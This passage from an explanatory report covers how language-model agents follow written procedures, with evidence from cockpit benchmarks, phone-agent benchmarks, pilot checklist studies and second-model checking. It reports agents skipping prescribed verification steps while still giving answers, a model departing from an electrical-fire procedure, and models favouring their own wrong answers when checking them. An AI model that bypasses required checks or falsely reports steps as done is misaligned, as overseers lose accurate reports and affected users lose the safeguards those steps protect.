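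The pattern also held across all 12 models. Yuan and colleagues compared the 20 tasks from the four emergencies in the table with the other 53. For every 10-percentage-point increase in overall success rate, a model tended to gain about 4 points on the 20 tasks and about 12 on the rest. The researchers also chose 20 control tasks that the four weakest models found about as hard as the emergency tasks, succeeding roughly 5% of the time on each set. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 40% of its runs on the emergency tasks and 80% on the controls.

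Half of the 20 tasks are electrical fires, so the gap depends heavily on one procedure. The researchers also picked the four emergencies after seeing where models had failed, which tends to exaggerate a difference. But they did not use GPT-5.6-sol to pick them, and it still did half as well on those emergencies. Greater general ability may not be enough to correct a mistake when the right answer is specific to one aircraft.

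### The same tasks with the handbook open

Yuan and colleagues did not repeat the 73 tasks with the relevant handbook page in the model's context, and no published study appears to have done so since. That experiment is needed to find out how many of these failures a written procedure would prevent.

Pilots can also make mistakes when working from memory. Au describes a United Airlines study of emergency descents in which crews working from memory sometimes forgot to deploy the speedbrake, the panels on the wings that help an aircraft descend quickly. Crews who read the checklist did not forget it. They took longer to complete the steps but reached a safe altitude sooner.

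Most work on language models and aircraft manuals is about advising people. In *LeRAAT*, Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues (2025) connected a language model to a flight simulator and had it retrieve passages for a human pilot from manuals and emergency procedures. Stanford University (2026) describes a similar iPad assistant that was used first in a simulator and then in the cockpit of a Learjet 25. In both cases, the pilot still carries out the procedure.

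The nearest comparison of performance with and without a procedure comes from a different field, fault diagnosis in computer systems. In *Flow-of-Action* (2025), a team of agents uses standard operating procedures (SOPs) to trace the causes of faults. When the researchers removed the SOPs, accuracy fell sharply. But this also disabled the part of the system that guided the agents through the steps, so the loss of the text may not explain the whole drop. When they removed only the prompts for that guidance, the agents could still identify the type of fault fairly well but were much worse at locating it.

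In the cockpit, having the page would probably help most with facts specific to one aircraft, such as the Seminole's open cowl flap, because the model would no longer have to guess them. It might help less with a model that finds reasons to disregard what it reads. For example, deepseek-v4-pro opened the vents even though the words ELECTRICAL FIRE appeared five times in its context. A good experiment would therefore count omitted steps separately from departures the model gives reasons for. It would also include runs in which the model has to find the right page itself, since only two of Au's 15 pilots turned to the correct checklist for a surging engine.

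## Putting a written procedure into a phone agent's prompt

In January 2024, Ding and colleagues trained the same language model with and without standard operating procedures (SOPs) and scored each version on the same phone tasks. Their system, MobileAgent, was an early attempt to put a written procedure in an agent's context, and it did slightly better with SOPs. But they made the SOPs from recordings of people doing the tasks, and may not have shown the SOPs to the model during the test.

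The model was Llama 2, which Meta had released the year before. It could not take images, so software turned each screen into a numbered list of its text and icons. The model had to return a type of action and, for a tap, the element to tap. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned it with LoRA, which saves computing resources by training a small set of extra weights and leaving the original ones unchanged.

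### Subtasks marked finished or unfinished

In one example, the user wants to find the best rated headphones on Amazon, and the correct next action is to type "best rated headphones". The ordinary prompt contains the user's instruction, the previous actions and a list of the elements on the screen. The SOP version adds five subtasks, each marked as finished or unfinished.

| Subtask | Mark | What the model can learn from it |
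|---|---|---|
| Search on the website | Finished | No need to look for the search page |
| View and click page content | Finished | No need to repeat this tap |
| Type "best rated headphones" | Unfinished | The next action, with the exact words |
| View and click page content | Unfinished | Something will need a tap later, but not what |
| Task complete | Unfinished | When to stop |

These subtasks are vaguer than the steps for booking a hospital appointment. "View and click page content" would fit almost any task on a phone. The marks are more useful because they record the model's place in the list, and the hospital example had no such record.

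Ding and colleagues also trained two versions in which the model received the ordinary prompt and wrote the plan itself. One version had to list the subtasks before its action, and the other also had to mark them as finished or unfinished. A model's output becomes part of its context as it writes, so a model that starts with a bad plan has to choose its action with that plan in its context. Writing the plan also takes time, since the average response grew from 21 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model produces) to 108 with a plan and 123 with a plan and marks. Ding and colleagues describe the SOP version as ten times faster than the version with a plan and marks, but by their own timings, 0.071 and 0.123 seconds, it is about 1.7 times faster.

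This isn't a clean test of whether a plan belongs in the input or the output, because the model had to guess the plan in its output, while the SOP came from someone who had done the task. A fairer test would have put the model's own plan into its input.

### Procedures made from recorded taps

The tasks came from *Android in the Wild*, a collection released by Rawles, Li and colleagues at Google (2023). Crowdworkers received instructions such as "show my schedule for next week in Google Calendar" and carried them out on emulated phones, using a mouse and keyboard. Software saved every screen and action. The collection has 715,142 recordings but only about 30,000 distinct instructions, because many people recorded the same task.

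Ding and colleagues made the SOPs for these tasks from recorded actions rather than writing them by hand, using a lookup table to sort the actions into types of subtask. A tap on "add to cart" became "add goods to cart", and taps on "agree" and "OK" both became a subtask for continuing. A tap on Google's icon became "search on the website", even where the text-recognition software had misread the icon as a "9". The researchers merged similar subtasks and left out what they called negative actions, such as going back and closing.

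The lookup table was the same for every app. A plus sign always became "add goods to cart", although in a clock app it usually adds an alarm, so some SOPs probably included steps that made no sense for the task. The recordings also contained mistakes. *Identifying User Goals from UI Trajectories* (2024) notes that a later subset, Android in the Zoo, was filtered to remove erroneous data. An SOP made from a faulty recording would prescribe one person's mistake as a step.

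A more serious problem is that the SOP came from the same recorded actions that were used as the right answers. Ding and colleagues write that SOPs differ even between recordings of the same instruction, because each one follows what a particular person did. When that person typed something, the lookup table copied the exact text into the SOP. In the headphones example, the first unfinished subtask is therefore identical to the right answer. The model could have got the words from the user's instruction, but the instruction doesn't show that this person typed next instead of scrolling or tapping. A hospital's SOP can't contain the answers in this way, because somebody writes it before the patient opens the app.

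Leaving out the negative actions made the SOPs tidier but less useful when something goes wrong. An agent that opens the wrong search result usually needs the back button, and one that gets a pop-up usually has to close it. Rawles and colleagues had already asked the crowdworkers to avoid unrelated taps, so the recordings probably contained fewer wrong turns than ordinary phone use. Ding and colleagues then removed many of the remaining corrections from the SOPs. The model could still press "back", which remained in its training data, but no SOP would have included it.

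### A gain of one and a half points

The table gives the average percentage of actions that each version got right. The overall score is the unweighted average of the scores on the five parts of the collection.

| Version | Overall | General | App installation | Google apps | Single steps | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 65.43 | 55.30 | 73.65 | 62.33 | 74.82 | 61.07 |
| Plan in the output | 62.08 | 52.10 | 71.65 | 56.23 | 74.18 | 56.22 |
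| Plan and marks in the output | 62.86 | 53.77 | 69.10 | 61.19 | 73.51 | 56.74 |
| SOP | 66.92 | 55.80 | 74.98 | 63.95 | 76.27 | 63.61 |

The SOP version scored 1.49 points higher than plain Llama 2. It scored higher on all five parts, by between half a point on general tasks and two and a half points on web shopping. The test set was large enough that the choice of test tasks is unlikely to explain the difference. But training also has a random element, and Ding and colleagues give only one score for each version, so it isn't clear how much the score would change if they trained the same version again.

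Both versions that wrote their own plans did worse than plain Llama 2. Ding and colleagues suggest that this is because each instruction had, on average, 29 different sequences of operations in the recordings. The model had to learn to predict which sequence a particular person had followed, and this cannot be determined from the instruction alone. The explanation is plausible, particularly as plans made up about four-fifths of the first planning version's output. If it is correct, the result is only weak evidence about whether planning helps an agent that is free to choose its own route.

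Fine-tuning mattered far more than SOPs. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could see the screens but had not been trained on these recordings, scored 52.96% at best, about 12 points below plain Llama 2. An agent that Rawles and colleagues trained from scratch to imitate the recordings outscored MobileAgent on this test, with 73.1%, as did Auto-UI, with 74.27%. Ding and colleagues claimed the top result only among large language models.

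### Scoring an agent on recorded screens

At each step of this test, the evaluation software gave the model a recorded screen rather than a running phone, and compared the model's action with what the person had done there. The matching rules from Rawles and colleagues are fairly lenient. A tap counts as correct if it lands within 14% of the screen from the recorded tap, or inside an enlarged box around the same element. A scroll only has to be along the same axis as the recorded one, vertical or horizontal.

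The partial match score is the number of correct actions divided by the number of actions in the recording. Ding and colleagues average this over all the recordings and call the result a "task complete score". The name is misleading, because the score measures how closely an agent follows one person's route, and an agent can score 80% on a five-step task that it would never have finished.

On a real phone, tapping an advertisement at the second step of the headphones task would take the agent to the advertiser's website. In the test, the agent loses one point and then receives the third recorded screen, as though it had tapped the right thing. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the assumptions of such tests. The history is also reconstructed from the recording, so it contains the person's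 actions and not the agent's mistakes.

A recorded test especially favors an SOP that marks steps as finished or unfinished, because the marks follow the recorded person's progress and are therefore right at every step, however badly the agent is doing. On a real phone, somebody or something has to decide whether each step has worked. An agent in a recorded test also can't go back from a wrong screen, so leaving the back button out of the SOPs, as Ding and colleagues did, could hardly lower its score.

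Recorded tests can be too harsh as well. One example in Ding and colleagues' code release asks for the news in Chile. The search results include pages from Al Jazeera, Reuters and the Independent, but only Al Jazeera counts as correct because the person recorded doing the task tapped it. An agent that chose Reuters would probably lose the point. In *MobiBench*, Im, Jo and colleagues (2025) had annotators mark every reasonable action on the screens of 508 phone tasks, and found an average of 2.95 per step. They then scored one agent on 105 tasks in several ways. It completed 32% of the tasks according to human judges who watched it work on an emulated phone, and 31% according to automatic checks of the phone's state, but scored only 16% when matched against a single recorded route.

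In live tests, an agent may complete far fewer tasks than its partial match score suggests. In *LlamaTouch*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran Auto-UI on working devices, with 102 tasks from the same collection and 394 new ones. An automatic check of the screens it reached counted 12.75% of the 102 tasks as complete. Even that was too high, since human judges accepted only nine of its runs across all 496 tasks. Much of the gap between 74% and 13% may come from counting tasks instead of steps. If an agent has a 74% chance of getting each step right, and the steps are independent, it will get all seven steps of a task right about 12% of the time. By the same arithmetic, MobileAgent's SOPs would raise the completion rate for seven-step tasks from about 5% to 6%.

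Rawles and colleagues knew that their method gave up some accuracy to be inexpensive to run and repeatable. When they had people check a sample of runs, partial match scores correlated with the share of tasks the agent actually completed. Later evidence is mixed. *UI-S1* (2025) found that scores on a similar recorded benchmark accounted for only 47% of the variation in live success on AndroidWorld, compared with 93% for a different recorded test that kept the model's own history. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning* also found a closer match to live results when the history included the model's own correct steps. For agents that operate desktop computers, *OpenCUA* (2025) reports a clear correlation between recorded and live scores when the live agent has at most 15 steps. That limit makes the two tests more alike because it leaves the agent few steps to recover from mistakes.

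Some newer tests allow for several routes. Im and colleagues accept any of the marked actions, and *ElderBench* (2026) merges several people's recordings of a task into a graph and accepts any path through it to the end. Both still depend on screens recorded in advance. According to *UItron* (2025), the same models scored consistently higher on live phones than on recorded screens, probably because they could explore and correct their errors. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) objects that matching against one recording reduces phone control to imitating a route. Developers of later agents, including *UI-Mem* (2026), often test them on running devices instead.

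A recorded test can therefore roughly rank agents that differ a lot. It is a poor guide to what a difference of 1.5 points means, and it cannot show whether an SOP helps an agent after it has made a mistake.

### Did the model have the SOP during the test?

Ding and colleagues write that they put SOPs into the training prompts and mixed these with the original samples, which "allows consistency with the original prompt" at prediction time. The most natural reading is that the model was trained with SOPs and tested without them. Other passages suggest that the test prompts also included SOPs. The example of the SOP version has the SOP in its prompt, and in explaining the results, Ding and colleagues credit SOPs with helping the model to understand the steps taken so far and choose the next one.

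Neither their code release nor their timings settle the question. The instructions for preparing the data produce a prompt with no SOP in it, but they are labelled as the base version and point to a folder with examples of SOP data. The evaluation script takes its prompts from a test file, so it would run with or without SOPs in them. The SOP version took exactly as long as plain Llama 2, but a model processes extra input so quickly that a short list might not show up in the timings.

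If the SOPs were only in the training prompts, the model did its tasks without a procedure to read, and the gain would be more like what a pilot gets from studying an expanded checklist on the ground and then flying without one. The gain might instead come from extra practice, since mixing two kinds of prompt may have given the model more training on each screen. Ding and colleagues do not report a version with the same amount of extra practice and no SOPs.

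If the SOPs were in the test prompts, the model had a list made from the right answers, showing which subtask came next and the exact words of anything the person typed. A gain of 1.49 points would be surprisingly small with that much help, which is probably the best evidence that the model did not have the SOPs during the test.

The model did not read instructions written before the task began in either case, which is what a developer who pastes an SOP into a prompt wants it to do. Other researchers could still test whether such instructions help, because tineding (2023) shared the trained model files from *ACT-SOP* on Hugging Face and the recordings are also public. Researchers could run the model on the same screens without an SOP, with an SOP made from the recording, and with an SOP written by someone who had seen only the instruction and the app. If only the SOP made from the recording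 helped, that would suggest the model was benefiting from the leaked answers.

### More information and worse predictions

Ding and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect SOPs to help. Let Y be the right action, X the ordinary prompt and Z the SOP. The entropy H(Y|X) measures how uncertain Y remains, on average, for somebody who knows X. Their argument rests on a standard result in information theory:

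H(Y|X,Z) ≤ H(Y|X)

On average, knowing the SOP as well as the prompt cannot make the right action more uncertain. At worst, the SOP is irrelevant and the uncertainty stays the same. But a particular SOP can leave even a perfect reasoner less sure than before, for example when it conflicts with what is on the screen. The entropies also describe the uncertainty of someone who knows the true probabilities of the actions, including exactly how often SOPs are wrong, whereas a language model may trust an SOP too much.

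A common measure of how good a model's probabilities are is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. It is zero if the model was certain and right, and it becomes very large if the model was nearly certain and wrong. A model's expected log loss has two parts:

expected log loss = H(Y|X,Z) + D

D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average gap between the true probabilities and the model's, and it is never negative. Adding an SOP cannot increase the first part, but it can increase D by more than it reduces the first part.

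An invented example shows how easily this can happen. Suppose a model gives the right action a probability of 0.70 without an SOP and 0.95 with an SOP that fits the situation. If the SOP doesn't fit, perhaps because the app has changed, the model still mostly follows it and gives the right action a probability of only 0.05. The base-2 log loss is 0.51 without an SOP, 0.07 with one that fits and 4.32 with one that doesn't.

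If q is the share of cases in which the SOP doesn't fit, the expected log loss with the SOP is 0.07 + 4.25q, which exceeds 0.51 when q is a little over 10%. If the model chooses actions in proportion to its probabilities, its expected accuracy is 0.95 − 0.90q, which falls below 0.70 only when q is above about 28%.

| Share of cases where the SOP does not fit | Expected log loss | Expected accuracy |
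|---|---|---|
| No SOP in the prompt | 0.51 | 70% |
| 0% | 0.07 | 95% |
| 5% | 0.29 | 90.5% |
| 10% | 0.50 | 86% |
| 20% | 0.92 | 77% |
| 30% | 1.35 | 68% |

When 20% of SOPs are wrong, the agent chooses the right action more often with the SOP than without it, but its log loss is nearly twice as high because it assigns very high probability to its wrong choices. This overconfidence matters if the agent is supposed to stop and ask the user whenever its confidence is low. A model that accounted for the 20% error rate would put about 80% on the SOP's action, not 95%. The inequality does apply to such a model, so reading the SOP would not increase its log loss on average.

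The SOPs in MobileAgent are an odd case for this argument, because Ding and colleagues calculated Z from the recorded actions, which include Y. Such an SOP is bound to reduce the uncertainty about Y, as an answer key would, and its mistakes are limited to those in the recording and the lookup table. An SOP that a developer writes for a real app can have other mistakes. For example, if the next update moves the registration button, the SOP could become wrong for every patient on the same day.

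## How a crew reads a checklist and how a model reads one

Researchers who watched airline pilots at work found that a reader can have a list in view and still not act on every item. The entropy argument does not account for this, because it treats an SOP as known once the text is in the model's context.

### What pilots do with the card

When a crew uses a normal checklist, both the pilot who calls an item and the pilot who answers should look at the control. Somebody also has to remember which item comes next. In *Cockpit Checklists*, the 1993 journal version of their NASA study, Degani and Wiener identify two safeguards in this routine. Set-up redundancy comes from the do-then-verify method, which gives the crew a second chance to catch a slip, and mutual redundancy comes from the pilots checking each other.

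For the NASA study, Degani and Wiener rode in the cockpit with 42 crews from one US airline, on 72 flights totaling about 140 hours. They did not tell the crews exactly what they were studying. They also interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines and searched accident and incident reports. They did not try to estimate how common each failure was.

Crews often lost one or both safeguards. Some callers kept their eyes on the card and never checked the control. Pilots flying often gave the right answer as soon as they heard the item, without looking, especially during the busy approach to landing. In some crews, one pilot called several items at once and the other gave a string of answers. At night, a few pilots took out the card but didn't turn on a light to read it, so they must have been reciting it from memory.

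Looking at the control does not always help. Many of the pilots told Degani and Wiener that they had looked at a control in the wrong position and seen it in the right one, because they were used to seeing it there. Something like this may have happened on Delta Air Lines Flight 1141, which crashed at Dallas–Fort Worth in 1988 after taking off without its flaps and slats extended. Unlike the crew of Northwest 255, this crew went through the flaps item. The second officer called "flaps", and the first officer answered "fifteen, fifteen, green light" less than a second later, which left little time to look at the handle, the gauge and the light.

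Keeping one's place is also difficult because a paper card has no marker for the current item. Some pilots slid a thumb down the card or ticked off items in grease pencil. Several airlines required pilots to announce a "hold" at the item where they had stopped, but most of those interviewed said they rarely did. The psychologist Donald Broadbent told the researchers that people use working memory to hold a kind of pointer to their place, and that almost any other activity can displace it. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Studies Suggest Methods for Optimizing Checklist Design and Crew Performance* (1995) quotes a survey in which a pilot described trying to read a checklist in the last 52 miles before Los Angeles, with six changes of radio frequency and a dozen transmissions.

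In 1983, a Republic Airlines jet lost both engines at 35,000 feet with plenty of fuel in its centre tank. The first officer had started the climb checklist alone, at an unusual time, and dealt with the flaps and a radio call partway through. He later wrote that he might have left the centre tank's pumps off. The crew switched on the pumps as they descended, and the engines restarted at about 12,000 feet.

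Ticking off items should reduce errors. Degani and Wiener cite estimates from the nuclear industry that operators make errors on 1% of items when they have no way to tick them off and 0.3% when they do. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a 30-item list falls from 26% to 9%. However, nobody measured those rates in a cockpit.

### How often crews depart from the routine

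*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports observations from 60 flights at three airlines. Berman, an airline pilot, observed the flights and recorded every departure from written procedure he could see, however small. He recorded 899, of which 391 involved monitoring, 314 operating the aircraft and 194 checklists.

| What the crew did with the checklist | Times |
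|---|---|
| Used the list to carry out the actions instead of confirming them afterwards | 48 |
| Answered without looking first, or gave an answer that was wrong | 43 |
| Omitted, misworded or only partly completed an item, or did not call the list complete | 42 |
| Started the list at a bad time | 31 |
| Recited the list from memory | 17 |
| Did not call for the list | 13 |

The errors averaged about three per flight, though half the flights had two or fewer. One airline's ten checklists had 197 calls and answers in total, so Dismukes and Berman think the error rate per opportunity was probably well under 1%. The counts are rough because Berman was the only observer on each flight and had to judge where pilots were looking from the direction their heads faced.

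Crews corrected only 28 of the 194 checklist deviations, or 14%. The second pilot helped most when the first forgot a whole list, suggesting it in 10 of 13 cases. But crews corrected just one of the 48 cases in which a pilot used the list to carry out the actions. When monitoring, captains corrected 28% of the first officer's deviations, while first officers corrected 12% of the captain's. Some first officers may have noticed a mistake and not wanted to mention it. Others may have let trivial ones pass, since 89% of the deviations on the 31 flights the researchers examined more closely had no visible consequence.

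### How a model finds the current step

Most language models calculate each new token from everything in their context, mainly with a mechanism called attention. At the point where the next token will go, the network computes a list of numbers called a query. It compares this with another list, a key, for each token already in the context. The closer the match, the more weight the earlier token gets:

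weight on token i = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

Here q is the query, kᵢ is the key for token i, and d is the length of each list. The weights add up to 1, and the network uses them to average information from the earlier tokens. It does this many times, in parallel and in successive layers. Training determines which queries match which keys.

Suppose the agent in the hospital example has chosen urology and now has a calendar on the screen. The SOP's line "choose a time" should strongly influence its next action, because the line fits both the calendar and the last line of the history. But nothing built into the calculation marks that line as the current step. The model can work out from word order that choosing a time comes after choosing a department, but word order alone doesn't show how far the task has got.

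A model can easily work out its place in an SOP when each step leads to a different screen. This is harder if the SOP includes two taps on "Confirm" and the history records only one, or if the history records a tap but not that the app rejected it. A developer can write the model's place into the context, as Ding and colleagues did by marking subtasks as finished or unfinished. These marks serve the same purpose as a crew member's thumb held next to the current item on a checklist card. But if the model writes the marks itself, a wrong one becomes part of the context for every later step.

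### How many instructions a model can follow

*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes early work from 2023 in which Liu and colleagues found that models retrieved information best from the beginning or end of a long input and worst from the middle.

Newer models have much less trouble recalling facts from any part of a moderately long text. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, about facts placed near the start, middle and end of an invented reference work. All five answered at least 98% of the questions correctly at lengths up to about 64,000 tokens, far longer than most SOPs. However, the models knew what to look for because they were asked about it. An agent looking at a payment button has to remember without being asked that the patient should have seen a consent notice first.

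Instruction-following tests are closer to what an SOP requires. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 models could write a business report that included up to 500 specified words. The best model included 68% of the words when given all 500, and models tended to favour earlier instructions.

Those scores are out of date. In May 2026, the software company Arize repeated the test with newer models. They included all 500 words, so Arize had to make the test harder by asking for more. According to Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words when asked for up to 5,000, apart from one dip. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at about 750, and Claude Opus 4.7 included only about half the words when asked for 5,000. But including a word is one of the simplest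 instructions, and Arize acknowledges that the test is a proxy for other kinds.

Eliav used more varied rules for a short essay, such as a word-count range, a fixed closing sentence, and words to include or avoid. The table shows how often each model followed every rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
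| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

These results look far worse than Arize's largely because Eliav's measure is all-or-nothing. A model that follows each of 80 rules 95% of the time, with independent failures, will follow all 80 in less than 2% of its essays. Independence is a reasonable assumption because Vasileva, in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 14 models on writing tasks and found that failures on different constraints were nearly independent. The models became unreliable at meeting all the constraints once there were more than five or six.

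A six-step SOP is easier to follow than six simultaneous constraints, because the agent usually has to carry out only one step at a time. Errors still accumulate. If the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, it gets all six right 74% of the time, which is the relevant figure if every step is a binding rule. A rule such as "never pay before the patient sees the notice" also applies throughout the run, so it competes with whatever step the agent is on.

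Real agents' prompts are messier than these tests. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) drew on the prompts of 50 working agents to make 707 test instructions, averaging 1,723 words and about 12 constraints each. The best model met every constraint in only 27% of cases. OpenAI's o1-mini met 60% of constraints stated plainly, but only 38% of those that applied under a condition ("if the output exceeds 100 words, ..."). The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones would probably score higher. Conditions may still be harder to follow than plain instructions, which matters for any SOP that contains exceptions.

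Some of these scores also depend on another model's judgment, since Qi and colleagues used GPT-4o to check constraints that ordinary code could not. Kutomanov cites a test with ten instructions in which 66% of answers passed on all ten when a model graded them, but only 21% did when a program graded them.

A rule's position can matter as much as its content. In one experiment in *Measuring What a Specification Determines* (2026), moving a rule within a technical document without rewording it raised compliance from 23% to 42%. Putting the rule in both places worked less well than putting it only in the better one. In aviation, by contrast, a duplicate flap check might have saved Northwest 255. A crew reaches the duplicate later and looks at the flaps again, whereas a model has both copies in its context from the start.

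That result came almost entirely from one of two models, so it may not generalize. Repetition does seem to help in long conversations. Kutomanov describes a 2024 study in which repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by 22 percentage points on average. Eliav found that putting the rules in the user's message instead of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) helped two of five models, hurt two and made no clear difference to the other, so developers have to test the placement on the model they use.

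### Why the mistakes should differ

A single agent has no independent second reader. If it wrongly concludes that it has shown the consent notice, that conclusion can enter the history, and the agent will probably treat the notice as shown from then on. Pilots also miss many of each other's mistakes, but on Berman's flights the other pilot caught most of the forgotten checklists. An agent working alone lacks that check, so it will probably leave more whole steps undone than a crew would.

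The agent also sees controls only through the observations it receives. A pilot who doubts the flap gauge can check the handle, while a phone agent may have only one screenshot, taken before the page finished loading. It can wait or scroll to get another, but only if it recognizes that it needs one. This should produce false confirmations, in which the agent reports a step as done because the screenshot doesn't show that it failed. But the software supplies a new screenshot at every step, so an agent is less likely to answer without a current observation, as pilots sometimes do.

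Pilots learn in training why a step exists. A model's training may cover why hospitals generally seek consent, but not why this hospital requires it before payment. The model might treat the consent notice as an obstacle to booking the appointment, or keep following a step after the reason for it no longer applies. Developers can add the reason to the SOP in one sentence. But a model given the reason may also use it to justify skipping the step, so the SOP should state when the model is allowed to skip it.

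Models don't get tired or worry about a late departure. Several pilots told Degani and Wiener that the checklist often became an automatic "sing-song", probably in part because of years of repetition. An agent that starts each booking with the same weights and a fresh context should follow its procedure as carefully on the hundredth booking as on the first. But it may get worse within a long run. Kutomanov describes *SEQUOR* (2026), in which models' compliance with a single constraint fell by more than 11% over a 50-turn conversation, and by more than 38% with several constraints at once. This decline resembles fatigue, but a model can start again with a fresh context.

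A crew hears one item at a time, but a model usually has the whole SOP in its context. The model can therefore prepare for later steps, for example by avoiding a payment button because a consent notice should come first. It can also jump ahead, because a payment button on the calendar page closely matches the SOP's last step. Supplying one step at a time would make such jumps less likely, but the model would no longer see what comes next.

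### A second model as the other pilot

Developers can add a second reader by having another model check the agent's work. This helps most if the two models make different mistakes. Pilots' mistakes overlap because pilots share training and expect the same settings, but two models' mistakes may overlap more if the models learned from much of the same text.

A second check is weakest when the same model produces the answer and checks it. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images, both their own and other models'. They judged each answer in a fresh context, without being told which model had written it. They were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how easy each error was to accept.

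Different models share errors as well. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.25 between models' errors when they judged whether claims were true. Pairs of models wrongly agreed on 13.3% of the false claims. If two models have error rates e₁ and e₂, and their errors have a correlation of r, the chance that both are wrong is:

e₁e₂ + r√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

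Suppose each model is wrong 10% of the time. With independent errors, both would be wrong 1% of the time, so the checker would miss a tenth of the agent's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.25, both are wrong 3.25% of the time, and the checker misses about a third. A second model is still well worth having, but it protects much less than its accuracy alone suggests. The correlation might differ for phone tasks. Earlier studies found that it increases as models become more capable.

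*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared types of reviewer over 900 sessions. The best reviewer for code was the same model in a fresh context, while the best for documents was a different model. Together, one review of each type found 56.7% of the errors, more than two fresh-context reviews by the same model. But the researchers had planted the errors, which may differ from those that models tend to make and overlook, so the experiment may underestimate how much a different model helps.

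For a phone agent, the checker's input may matter as much as the choice of checking model. If the agent and the checker both get the same half-loaded screenshot and a history recording that the patient saw the notice, the checker can easily repeat the agent's mistake, even if it was trained very differently. A new screenshot would help, as would ordinary code that reads the app's own record of the booking.

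## Showing steps one at a time and checking that they were done

An agent with the whole SOP in its context can lose track of which step it is on or jump ahead. A developer can reduce both risks by having ordinary software give the agent one step at a time instead. The software then needs some evidence that the agent has finished a step before it releases the next one, and the easiest evidence to get is the agent's own report.

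Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, compared giving models a whole SOP at once with giving them the same SOP one step at a time, in 15,475 runs. All four models followed the procedures more often, by a loose measure, when they got one step at a time. Only the smallest model's results clearly improved, and the three larger models gave fewer correct answers.

### The same SOP delivered in two ways

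The tasks came from *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026), a collection that Amazon researchers built to test agents on business procedures. Industry experts wrote SOPs for work such as registering patients, classifying dangerous goods and moderating content. A language model then tidied the SOPs and generated test cases and software tools, and the experts checked its work. The tools are mock-ups that return answers the researchers stored in advance, for example when an agent looks up a patient's insurance status.

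Schabert and Peters used 13 of these SOPs, each covering one domain. They first rewrote each SOP using the words MUST, SHOULD and MAY, which have fixed meanings in internet standards. They also named the exact tool for each step and specified decision thresholds and how to handle unusual cases.

In one condition, the agent had the whole rewritten SOP in its system prompt. In the other, a server held the SOP. The agent requested a step, carried it out and sent back a short structured report, and the server then sent the next step. The four models were Ministral 3 8B, which is small and cheap; DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 5, which are much larger; and Kimi K2.5, the strongest. Each model tried each task once in each condition.

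Rewriting the SOPs seems to have mattered more than showing them one step at a time. In a preliminary study with DeepSeek V3.2, the agent got 61% of answers right with the original SOPs, 83% with the rewritten SOPs, and 78% when the rewritten SOPs were shown one step at a time. Adding words like MUST made hardly any difference by itself, so most of the benefit probably came from the tool names, thresholds and unusual cases in the rewritten SOPs.

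### Correct answers from runs that bypassed the SOP

To measure adherence, Schabert and Peters used a log of the tools each agent called. They worked out which tools each task should need and calculated:

coverage = expected tools that the agent called / all expected tools

A run counts as adherent if its coverage is at least one half. Grounded success is the share of all runs that are both adherent and correct. A correct answer from a run below the threshold is ungrounded.

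Half is a low threshold, chosen because some SOPs branch or let the agent stop early. The measure also checks only the names of the tools, so a run can count as adherent even if the agent calls them in the wrong order, enters the wrong patient's details and ignores the results. In the hospital example, an agent that skipped only the consent notice would have completed five of the six steps. A similar measure would count its booking as a grounded success, even though the agent had broken the SOP's one binding rule.

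The table gives the results for 12 domains, with whole-text delivery first and step-by-step delivery second. (The researchers left out video annotation, which branches too widely for the threshold to work.)

| Model | Adherence | Correct answers | Grounded success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% to 95% | 65.5% to 67.8% (not significant) | 61.0% to 67.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% to 97% | 81.7% to 79.2% | 78.6% to 79.0% (not significant) |
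| GLM 5 | 92% to 99% | 86.9% to 82.2% | 84.8% to 82.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% to 99% | 87.8% to 84.0% | 85.5% to 83.8% (not significant) |

Ungrounded answers fell from between 2.1% and 4.5% of runs to 0.2% or 0.3%. This drop accounts for about two-thirds of Ministral's 6.5-point gain in grounded success. Its raw success, which counts correct answers whether grounded or not, rose by only 2.3 points, which could be chance. The larger models' raw success fell by between 2.5 and 4.7 points.

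Ungrounded answers were most common in the "know your business" domain, where the agent has to verify a company's details. When the agents received the whole SOP at once, between 31% and 49% of each model's correct answers were ungrounded, including 48% of Kimi's. Schabert and Peters write that these runs used none of the prescribed verification tools, but their measure includes any run that used fewer than half of them, so some agents may have made a few of the checks. When the agents received one step at a time, the share fell to 8% for Ministral and zero for the other models.

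However, showing steps one at a time did not always lead the agents to replace their shortcuts with properly checked correct answers. DeepSeek got 73 of the 90 companies right when it was given the whole SOP, but 36 of those answers were ungrounded. When it was given one step at a time, it got only 35 right, all of them grounded. If the law requires the checks, the 36 ungrounded answers were failures, and the number of acceptable answers fell only from 37 to 35. If the SOP is only a reminder, the ungrounded answers were useful too, and step-by-step delivery cut the number of useful answers by about half.

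### Where seeing one step helped and where it hurt

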